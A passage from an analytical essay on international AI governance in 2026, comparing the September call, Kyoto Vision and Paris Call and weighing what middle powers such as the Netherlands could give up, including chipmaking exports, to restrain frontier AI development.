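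The two are in some political tension, though, because Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, led the Kyoto initiative less than two weeks after Trump rejected international control of AI at the UN. A government that wanted its September signature to put pressure on Washington could have stayed away from Kyoto, or at least explained how the two were compatible. The four evidently also valued good relations with the United States, and neither document required them to choose.

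By 22 October, Norway had not decided whether to endorse the Kyoto Vision, according to Rønning's *Ber Norge vise mot og avvise omstridt Trump-initiativ* (2026). Annelin Eriksen, president of the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters, wanted the government to take a stand against Trump's research policy. Critics in Germany feared that money would move away from universities and that politicians would gain more control over research. Norway's indecision was not a sign of greater caution about AI.

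### Washington's and Beijing's responses

The day after Norway and Finland's call appeared, Trump told the General Assembly that his country opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and that he meant to promote the technology, not restrain it. His remarks appear in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua published in Global Times. Trump also said that his government would watch the technology closely and keep its lead safely and responsibly. He did not mention the call in the passages that Xinhua quoted, and he may have been answering the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who had asked for a multilateral framework with independent oversight.

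The administration takes much the same position at home. Its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it."

The administration does accept safety promises that companies make voluntarily and to Washington. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on safety practices, on 29 September. The accord came eight days after the September call, but there is no sign that the call prompted it. The Hugging Face hack and domestic politics are more likely reasons.

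The US government had previously required a little more of its labs. In 2023, Joe Biden ordered companies to report when they trained models with more than a set amount of computing power. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The rule did not limit training, but it ended the same way as Colombia's exploration halt, which also depended on who was president.

China supports international governance of AI but did not sign the call. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and the government published an action plan that supported a leading role for the UN, common safety standards and more help for developing countries. China had also signed the declarations from Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 and France's AI summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain declined to sign the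 French declaration.

China's proposals overlap considerably with what Norway and Finland asked for, so its absence is weak evidence that it opposes testing or a UN institution. Beijing may prefer an organisation it designed and would host, or it may not have wanted to join a text written by two NATO members. But none of its proposals would have capped what Chinese labs train, and it has little reason to accept a cap while Trump promises to win the AI race.

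### The Paris Call

No companies signed the September call, but France's president, Emmanuel Macron, included them in a meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

Six countries and ten companies signed the resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. A day later, the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitted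 Sakana AI, a Japanese company.

Neither the United States nor China signed, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Google and Meta did not sign either. Both had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they were willing to make some safety promises. They may have objected to the Paris wording, or preferred not to make promises to foreign governments while their own was rejecting international control.

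The Paris Call covers much of the same ground as the September call, mostly in softer language.

| Subject | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Companies should face mandatory tests and give evaluators enough access | Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Incidents | Governments should share reports of serious ones | Signatories see value in aligning existing reports and sharing them in good time |
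| Institution | UN members should explore one that could verify compliance | Signatories would explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |
| Stopping a model | Not mentioned | Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut models down, including during training |
| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Governments offer them confidential channels |

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call lacked teeth, Stanciuc reported. The declaration contains no shared risk limits at which every developer would have to stop.

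The text supports this criticism. Developers agree to back independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already lets a few outsiders test its models would not have to change anything. The promise to publish evaluation results covers only "non-sensitive findings". Signatories do commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but that adds little where those standards are weak or absent.

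The shutdown clause is the only one that deals directly with training. It requires developers to be able to stop a model but does not say when they must. Companies can already end a training run by turning off the machines. The clause also covers only operations a developer controls, so it would not help with a stolen model or one that anyone can download.

The Paris Call is weaker on limits than a promise several of the same companies made in 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Google and Meta, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company chose its own thresholds, which is a serious weakness, but the promise could in principle require a company to stop a training run. The Paris declaration cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork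 but does not repeat that promise.

The Paris Call still improves on the September call in one respect. Governments with no frontier lab had asked companies to act, and two frontier labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, have now signed a text that covers some of the same requests. Their own staff, customers and critics can hold them to it. But the promises are vague enough that it would be hard to show that either company had broken one.

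### Whether the September call led to the Paris Call

There is some evidence that the Paris and September calls are connected. The version on the host's website, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), names the September call as one of five efforts that laid the groundwork for it. Five of the first six countries to sign in Paris, all except France, had also signed in September. Only about a tenth of UN members signed in September, so this overlap is far larger than chance would produce.

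But governments that worry about AI would probably sign both documents even if neither had influenced the other. Von Stein found the same difficulty in judging whether the IMF's Article VIII had changed its members' conduct. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, the three countries that joined by the next day, were not among the September signatories.

France also had its own reasons to hold the meeting. Macron convened it under his Global Tech Thinkers initiative, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). France had hosted an AI summit in 2025 and the 2026 G7 summit in Evian, which had AI on its agenda, and the Paris Peace Forum takes place every autumn. A French meeting on AI in November 2026 would have been unsurprising even without the September call.

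The companies had also already shown interest. Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre. They are unlikely to have changed their minds in the two days since the call appeared. Their requests were close to what they signed in Paris.

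The September call probably helped Macron find governments that were ready to sign and gave the drafters language to build on. The summer hack better explains the timing of both documents. Showing that the call put pressure on the labs would require a case where a company accepted something in Paris that it had resisted before September, and none of the Paris commitments seems to fit.

Britain's G20 presidency may be a better test of the September call's influence. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to use it to broker a global agreement. After the Paris meeting, Britain planned to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, so neither would have to join a new group to take part. If the British proposals borrow from the September call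 and either country accepts something it had refused before, there will be stronger evidence that the call had influence.

### Is there a Colombia of AI?

The AI equivalent of Colombia would be a state with a frontier lab, or with a good chance of getting one, that refused to let companies train models beyond some limit.

No state with frontier AI labs appears to have limited the capability of the models they train as of early December 2026. The United States and China have not. American controls on chip exports limit training in China, not in the United States. California, where most American labs have their headquarters, passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not restrict what they train. The EU's AI Act can keep an unsafe model off the European market, but it does not limit capability either.

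The table shows which statements the main candidates endorsed. The second column lists one or more prominent developers in each country, most of them well behind the frontier.

| Country | Developers | September call, at launch | Paris Call, by 10 November | Kyoto Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Cohere | Yes | Yes | No |
| France | Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Germany | Black Forest Labs | Yes | No | Yes |
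| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | Sakana AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | Google DeepMind | No | Yes | Yes |
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | No | No | Yes |
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba | No | No | No |

Britain is the hardest state to classify because Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading labs, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Britain would lose jobs and influence if it limited training, though Google could move some of the work elsewhere. Britain has imposed no such limit. It signed the Paris Call, although Google, which owns the country's only frontier lab, declined to. That might have been mildly awkward for the British government, but it gave up little by signing.

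France, like Colombia, has an industry of its own to restrain. Mistral AI is one of Europe's best-known developers of language models, and the French government could plausibly help it, or a successor, reach the frontier. Macron does not intend to give up that chance. At the UN he said that a race to develop frontier models was under way and that France intended to take part. In October he devoted a whole meeting of his defence council to AI, putting it on a par with nuclear weapons and space, according to Loupia's *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* (2026).

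On 2 December, less than a month after the Paris Call, the French presidency announced EFAI, a public-private initiative to advance European research in "sovereign" AI (AI that does not depend on foreign companies). The announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), appeared the same day as a separate "Paris call" for European technological and industrial leadership.

France's position is internally consistent. Macron argues that countries need their own computing power and models partly so that they can audit the systems they use instead of relying on a few private companies. A state that can build advanced models may well be better at testing them, and it would have more to offer in a negotiation over limits. But France has not yet offered to give anything up. In this respect it resembles Pakistan, which joined the fossil fuel treaty bloc and then took bids for offshore exploration.

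Canada has signed both safety statements and stayed out of the Kyoto Vision, which gives it the most consistent record on paper of the countries with a developer. It also led the landmine negotiations in the 1990s and helped found the alliance against coal power, and officials who remember those campaigns may hope to repeat them. But the government is also funding AI development. In 2024 it set aside C$2.4 billion for AI, mostly for computing power, and later promised up to C$240 million of that to help Cohere pay for computing capacity.

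Canada could make a real sacrifice by refusing to spend that money on any training run above a certain size until outside evaluators had approved the developer's safety plan, and accepting that Cohere might fall further behind or move to the United States. Cohere concentrates on business software and may never want to train a model of that size, in which case Canada would give up about as little as Denmark did when it cancelled a licensing round with one applicant left. The Emirates would give up more by accepting such a condition, because they have far more money to spend on computing and American partners who are building a vast data centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

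## What states without frontier labs could give up

Canada and the Emirates could attach limits to the money they spend on AI, but some other states without a frontier lab control things that labs need far more than they need subsidies. Unlike a country with no oil, which can do little about the oil that others pump, a country with no lab may make the machines, chips or memory that every lab depends on. It may also host data centres or be an important market for AI companies. Withholding any of these would be a sacrifice, and it could slow development even if it didn't influence the American or Chinese governments.

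### Suppliers of machines, chips and memory

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips that train frontier models. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, using chemicals from Japan and machines from the Dutch company ASML. Most of the fast memory that sits beside each chip comes from South Korea. The table gives rounded estimates of what Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would each put at risk by withholding their part. The Dutch figure is for 2026 and covers all of ASML's sales, and the others are for 2025.

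| Country | Product | Share of world supply | Yearly sales at risk | Sales compared with GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | All | €44–45 billion | 3.7% |
| Taiwan | The most advanced processors | About 90% | $70 billion | 8% |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | About 80% | $28 billion | 1.5% |
| Japan | Light-sensitive chemicals for the finest chip patterns | About 90% | A few billion dollars | Under 0.1% |

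ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, has more customers than it can serve. Its third-quarter sales were €11.7 billion and its net profit was €5 billion (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). It expects sales of €44 to 45 billion for the whole year, about 36% more than in 2025 (金融界, 2026, *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高*). ASML's customers expect the shortage to last until at least 2028.

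The Dutch government has already shown that it can stop ASML's exports. It has not let the company ship EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for some less advanced models. It did both at American urging, and ASML found other buyers. In October 2025 the company expected much lower Chinese demand in 2026, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q3 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), yet its total sales then reached a record. The US government would not support a halt aimed at slowing American labs, and ASML would not have other customers to make up for the lost sales.

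Taiwan would give up the most. About 58% of TSMC's $122 billion of revenue in 2025 came from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, and roughly three-quarters of the total came from North America. Taiwan also relies on American weapons, and perhaps American forces, to deter a Chinese invasion, so its government probably has less freedom to offend the United States than almost any other.

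South Korea has a similar need for American protection and less control over the memory market. Its two memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, compete with the American company Micron, which supplies most of the remaining memory. Micron couldn't replace them quickly, but it would have a strong incentive to try, and American money would be available to help.

Japan could withhold essential chipmaking chemicals while losing very little direct revenue, because they cost so little compared with the chips. It did something similar in July 2019, when it tightened export controls on three of these chemicals bound for South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Korean chipmakers kept their plants running by using up stocks, buying from a plant in Belgium that a Japanese company partly owned, and helping local firms develop substitutes. Korean consumers boycotted Japanese goods. Japan eased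 the controls in 2023. Because such inputs cost little, customers can also afford to stockpile them and, given a few years, to make their own.

A halt to Dutch machine exports would be harder to get round but slow to take effect, because chipmakers would keep using the machines they have. They could also make fewer phone chips and more AI chips, since AI companies pay more, so phone buyers would probably notice the shortage before the labs did. The Netherlands could act faster by also stopping spare parts and maintenance, since the installed machines would gradually fail without them. The United States could respond by withholding the light sources for ASML's EUV machines, which ASML makes in San Diego.

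### Data centres and markets

Countries that host data centres have less to withhold. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from an AI governance group at Oxford, estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power. China has perhaps 15%, which leaves around a tenth for everyone else. Chatham House counts well over 5,000 data centres in the United States and over 400 in China. The Emirates' planned campus may soon be the largest in the world, but Chatham House notes that it depends on Nvidia and OpenAI.

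A host that turned away a new data centre would lose much less than the headline investment. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, estimates what it would cost several countries to build a frontier model together. Leicht puts the cost of 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres at $275 to 300 billion, or roughly $50 billion a gigawatt. Most of that pays for imported chips. The host would lose construction work, some taxes and a few permanent jobs, and the developer would look for another country with spare electricity. Closing a data centre that already holds the chips would hurt the developer more, but few investors would trust the host again.

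The European Union's leverage comes from its 450 million consumers and about a sixth of the world economy. It could refuse access to any model whose developer had not met its conditions. This has worked with data protection, where many companies applied European rules worldwide because running two systems cost more than running one. Whether it would work with AI depends on what Europe demands. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides. On one view, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give Europeans more paperwork, so European rules change little elsewhere. On the other, companies that sign the EU's code of practice will follow it everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and adapting a model for each market is expensive.

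The second view is plausible for testing and security, which developers need anyway, but less plausible for a limit on capability. Suppose a lab earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU. It would probably spend money on tests to keep that fifth. If it had to stop training larger models to stay in that market, it would risk the other four-fifths, because customers everywhere might move to a rival that had not stopped. The EU can therefore use its market to obtain modest restraint much more easily than a halt.

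### Six pledges the Netherlands could make

The Netherlands is a useful example because it could make almost every kind of pledge. The table ranks six pledges by how much the country would have to give up. The costs are rough first-year estimates that exclude the effects of any American retaliation and assume a Dutch GDP of €1.2 trillion.

| Pledge | Sales or spending affected each year | Cost to the Dutch economy | Share of GDP |
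|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a statement | None | Almost nothing | About 0% |
| Renounce a Dutch frontier model | None at present | Nothing now | About 0% |
| Support making access to the EU market conditional | €1 billion of spending on American models | €0–2 billion | Up to 0.2% |
| Hold ASML to its 2026 capacity for EUV machines | €4 billion | €2.2 billion | 0.2% |
| Stop exporting EUV machines | €13 billion | €7 billion | 0.6% |
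| Stop exporting all lithography machines | €44–45 billion | €25 billion | 2% |

The Netherlands has already made the first pledge twice, by signing the September and Paris statements.

By renouncing a frontier model, the Netherlands would give up an option it has no funded plan to use, and it might save money. Leicht puts the cost of a shared model at $500 billion over four years, split among the EU, Canada and Australia. The Dutch economy is about 5% of their combined economy, so the Dutch share would be about $6.5 billion a year. The closest thing to a Dutch stake in a future frontier lab is ASML's holding of roughly 11% in Mistral, which it bought for €1.3 billion in 2025. If the pledge covered investment abroad, ASML would have to sell, but it would get the market price.

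If American labs sell $100 billion of services a year and Dutch customers buy in proportion to the country's 1% of the world economy, Dutch spending is about €1 billion. If those services are worth three times what customers pay, denying the labs market access would cost the Netherlands a net €2 billion a year. The loss would be near zero if the labs met the conditions for access, and smaller than €2 billion if users could switch to other models. The Netherlands would also have to persuade the rest of the EU to take part, since it cannot easily close its own part of the single market.

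For ASML, multiplying lost sales by the gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of making the machines, gives a rough measure of lost output. The company expects a margin of about 56% this year. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) gave its 2026 capacity for the standard kind of EUV machine as about 65 and planned to add 30% in 2027. These machines cost at least €200 million each. Cancelling the planned increase would therefore cost about

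65 × 0.3 × €200 million × 0.56 ≈ €2.2 billion a year,

and stopping exports of all 65 would cost

65 × €200 million × 0.56 ≈ €7.3 billion.

Stopping all of ASML's sales, including older machines and maintenance, would cost about €25 billion. Foreign shareholders own most of the company and would bear much of the lost profit. The Dutch treasury might lose €3 to 4 billion in corporation tax, less than 1% of its revenue. But ASML employs more than 20,000 people in the Netherlands and supports many suppliers there. In 2024 the government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven to keep the company expanding at home.

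If the Netherlands held ASML to its present capacity, it would limit future output and leave existing output alone, as Colombia's halt does, at roughly the same cost as a share of GDP. This would be a clearer sign of commitment than Denmark's cancelled licensing round. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales* (2026) reports that ASML cannot keep up with demand, so a government that was not serious about restraint would have little reason to turn away those sales.

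A less costly export halt would achieve less. The Netherlands could refuse to sell chipmaking machines to factories in the United States and lose almost nothing, because so many customers are waiting that TSMC or Samsung would buy them instead. But TSMC would then use the machines to make chips for the same American labs.

A conditional pledge could be useful and cost little. The Dutch government might promise to stop exports only if a lab trained a model beyond an agreed danger point. If the threat worked, the Netherlands would lose nothing. But it would work only if others believed that the coalition governing in The Hague at the time would accept a loss of up to 2% of GDP, and Colombia's experience gives them little reason to believe this.

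### The order of June 2026

States that supply the labs also depend on them, as a US order showed in June. On the 12th, the US government told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's foreign employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone.

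The government worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking. Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique that exposed minor, known flaws, and that other companies' models could find them too. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The order did not last. Fortune (2026) reported that in late June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

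Foreign customers therefore lost two Anthropic models for less than three weeks, and could still use the company's other models and its competitors'. The practical harm was probably small, but the precedent was more worrying for these customers, because the US government had used export control law to cut off allies overnight, apparently without thinking much about them. Leicht argues that the effect on allies was collateral damage from a domestic security decision. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) called the order a reversal of American policy, and *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) described the shock among Canadian technology companies.

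Because of this dependence, a government that angers Washington by withholding chips or machines might lose access to the best models, and the loss would grow as its economy came to rely on them. But access is worth less if a foreign government can end it in an afternoon, so a state gives up less by risking it. The order also restricted a frontier model more forcefully than anything in the September or Paris statements, and it came from the country that rejects international control.

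### A coalition without the superpowers

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have designed an agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Middle powers could start it without the United States or China. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member's research crossed agreed red lines, all the members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

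The agreement would take effect only when its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, a state could sign without provoking a superpower alone. This solves part of the stag hunt problem, because no state has to act before enough others have committed. It also means that a state gives up little by signing early, so its signature is weak evidence of how much it would be willing to give up.

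The population condition is hard to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have about 30% of world GDP but only about 9% of world population. Adding India would raise the population share to about 27%, but India did not sign even the September call. Without India, the group would need several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. The conditions also don't require control of the chip supply chain, so the agreement could in principle take effect without the Netherlands, Taiwan or Japan, the potential members best able to enforce it.

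Critics object that Washington could get members to defect one at a time, for example by offering one of them investment or threatening its security. The designers originally answered that acting in unison would spread the harm from retaliation. When a critic pointed out that the United States can pressure countries individually, one of the designers conceded that the first version had not dealt with this. The designer suggested very heavy penalties for defectors, but thought the coalition would ultimately need leaders convinced that superintelligence threatened their countries' survival, or at least their independence.

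Penalties look like a weak way to keep states in a pledge, since the landmine treaty's members imposed none on the five states that left. A coalition of democracies would find it awkward to punish Japan or South Korea, and could not replace the American troops stationed in either country.

The structure of the chip industry gives the coalition a better answer than penalties do. Oil producers can replace one another, so one country's restraint leaves a gap that others fill. Chipmaking needs every stage. If three countries each control a stage that nobody else can perform, the United States has to win over all three before production can resume. Suppose each has only a 25% chance of withstanding American pressure, independently of the others. The chance that at least one holds out is

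1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%.

If the plan needed all three to hold, the chance would be 0.25³, or under 2%. The 58% figure is too optimistic, because the chances would not be independent and the last country holding out would face all the pressure alone. But the calculation shows why a coalition of suppliers could survive some defections that would ruin a coalition of oil producers.

Even a successful blockade would leave the labs with the chips they already have, most of which are under American control. The plan's designers accept that timing matters, since American or Chinese leaders who thought superintelligence was close might endure years of sanctions to get it first. To stop them, the blockading states would then have to threaten military force, and it is difficult to imagine NATO members attacking an American data centre.

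### Starting with Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which both have frontier labs. The two countries would also be the first members of the council that runs the coalition. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction.

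The agreement would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and be monitored by inspectors. Members would track new chips from the factory and bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, since these would let developers do more with the same number of operations.

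These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the permitted maximum to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. Mistral's larger models probably exceed the maximum too, so France would have to give up something it already has.

Scher and colleagues expect the two superpowers to draw or pressure almost everyone else into the agreement. They say a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. States that supply chips and machines would help enforce the agreement, and those with particular leverage might gain seats on the council. MIRI has also argued that the agreement could work without universal membership if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing.

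Such a coalition would be far more powerful than one of middle powers. But its designers acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, and pledges from other states are supposed to help create that will. The proposal is therefore a better guide to what suppliers could do after the United States and China agreed than to how they might bring about an agreement. A Dutch promise to help track every new machine, for instance, would remove one American or Chinese excuse for refusing, and the Netherlands would give up little by making it.

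### Leicht's case against outside pressure

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that states without frontier labs should mostly stop trying to influence how American and Chinese labs develop AI. He thinks these attempts have little effect and make matters worse.

His main example is the EU's AI Act. He accepts that its code of practice applies the safety rules effectively, but doubts that the EU would enforce them if they became a real burden. A company could ask the American government for help, and European leaders who need American military support would probably give way. He also thinks such rules worked best when few politicians were paying attention, because officials could agree on details and companies could build their systems around them before opponents noticed. That is no longer possible with AI.

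Leicht's claim about enforcement resembles Downs and colleagues' point about treaties, since companies may be complying only because the rules demand little. Trump's speech at the UN in September also fits the argument. But some rules that demand little could still be worth having. If European law makes a lab report a serious incident it would otherwise have kept secret, governments elsewhere learn something too. Leicht doubts that this adds much to what California's law already requires.

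He is less persuasive on the harm. He says American safety advocates now have to answer the charge of importing European ideas, and that loud campaigns for outside pressure have led Washington to reject international agreements more firmly. Both claims are plausible, but he offers little evidence of how many minds the charge or the campaigns have changed. The administration already had commercial and military reasons to reject international control.

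Leicht makes an exception for states in the semiconductor supply chain, which he says have "real leverage", although using it would be "economically suicidal". Some might still use it if AI damaged their economies badly enough. In *The Awareness Gap*, he calls controls on exports of ASML's machines "an appealing desperation move". If he is right, the threat of such controls becomes more credible as these countries do worse, because they have less to lose. An American government that wanted to keep receiving the machines would then have a reason to share AI's benefits with its suppliers, whether or not it cared about their views on safety.

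Leicht would rather have middle powers prepare for AI, by defending themselves against misuse and protecting their workers, than try to stop it. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), he and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argue that these countries can compete in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. Doing so would probably benefit them more than another statement. It would also make them more dependent on American models, so they would have more to lose if they later wanted to show restraint.

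### Building a model in order to have one to give up

A state would give up much more by renouncing a frontier model if it had a realistic plan to build one. The *Blueprint* from Oxford recommends a multinational partnership and cites Airbus and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as precedents. Leicht has estimated the cost of such a project.

| Item | Leicht's estimate over four years |
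|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to keep voters and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy, and access to foreign AI agents | $16 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Besides the money, the project would need about three million Nvidia chips, and Washington could block their export. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would threaten to withhold ASML's machines and other supplies if the United States cut off the chips. He thinks this threat would be more believable than one meant to halt American development, because members would be asking only to keep buying. To discourage defection, each member would commit most of its money and staff in advance and lose them if it left. Leicht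 does not expect governments to agree to any of this.

If states without frontier labs built one, they would have something valuable to trade. A coalition with a model nearly as good as the best American one could offer to stop if the United States and China did too. But it would first have added a third competitor to the race. After spending $500 billion, it would also have employees, investors and ministers who wanted to carry on. Only South Africa has given up a nuclear arsenal it built itself, so governments should not expect it to be easy to give up a frontier lab.

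Other writers favour cheaper plans. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep prices down and give users a choice. Leicht replies that such a model would be of little use if the United States restricts the best ones, and hardly necessary if it does not. Brookings, an American research institute, suggests that middle powers coordinate government purchases so that their own AI companies have reliable customers. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, thinks middle powers should pool their leverage and bargain for access before considering spending hundreds of billions.

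Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises middle powers against building a rival model. It recommends that they instead offer data centres and diplomatic support in return for guaranteed access to American AI, and be ready to sell chips and machines to China if Washington refuses. It also suggests that they demand a slowdown if the United States seems about to become dominant, though it thinks Washington might refuse.

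Most of these plans use the same leverage as the proposals for restraint, but to gain access to models. If the Netherlands threatened to withhold chipmaking machines unless Dutch companies got better models, American labs would have a reason to keep building such models. The Netherlands could not easily use the same threat to get the labs to stop. A government that wants both access and restraint will have to decide which it would give up first, and so far the governments concerned have put much more effort into access.

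### What twenty jurisdictions have adopted

Schwab and colleagues examined the rules for general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. They counted rules as of 30 July 2026 in four areas: assessing the largest risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

Sixteen jurisdictions had rules or guidance in at least three of the four areas. Eleven covered all four, but only five had more than one provision in each. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and the rest were in documents such as strategies and voluntary guidelines. Prohibitions dealt with how people use a system nearly four times as often as with what the system can do, so authorities usually have to wait for someone to misuse it before they can act.

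Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models. Several had set up bodies to test models, but almost none of these bodies could act on their findings. A count of provisions is a crude measure, since one strict law may matter more than ten guidelines. The lack of any binding duty to evaluate is harder to dismiss, especially as the September call asked companies to accept mandatory tests.

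Most governments would give up far less by adopting such a duty than by withholding chips or machines. A small country might worry that developers would leave its market to avoid complying. It could reduce that risk by accepting tests developers had already run for the EU, while keeping the legal right to refuse a model that failed. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can fill such gaps before agreeing internationally on which capabilities to prohibit.

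Kenya may provide an early test of whether states without frontier labs will give something up. It signed the September call, and Schwab and colleagues list it with Nigeria among the countries drafting the most demanding obligations for developers. Kenya has a small market and no chips to withhold, so a developer could leave without losing much revenue. If its parliament passed those obligations anyway, Kenya would risk losing access to frontier models, a risk it did not take by signing the call.
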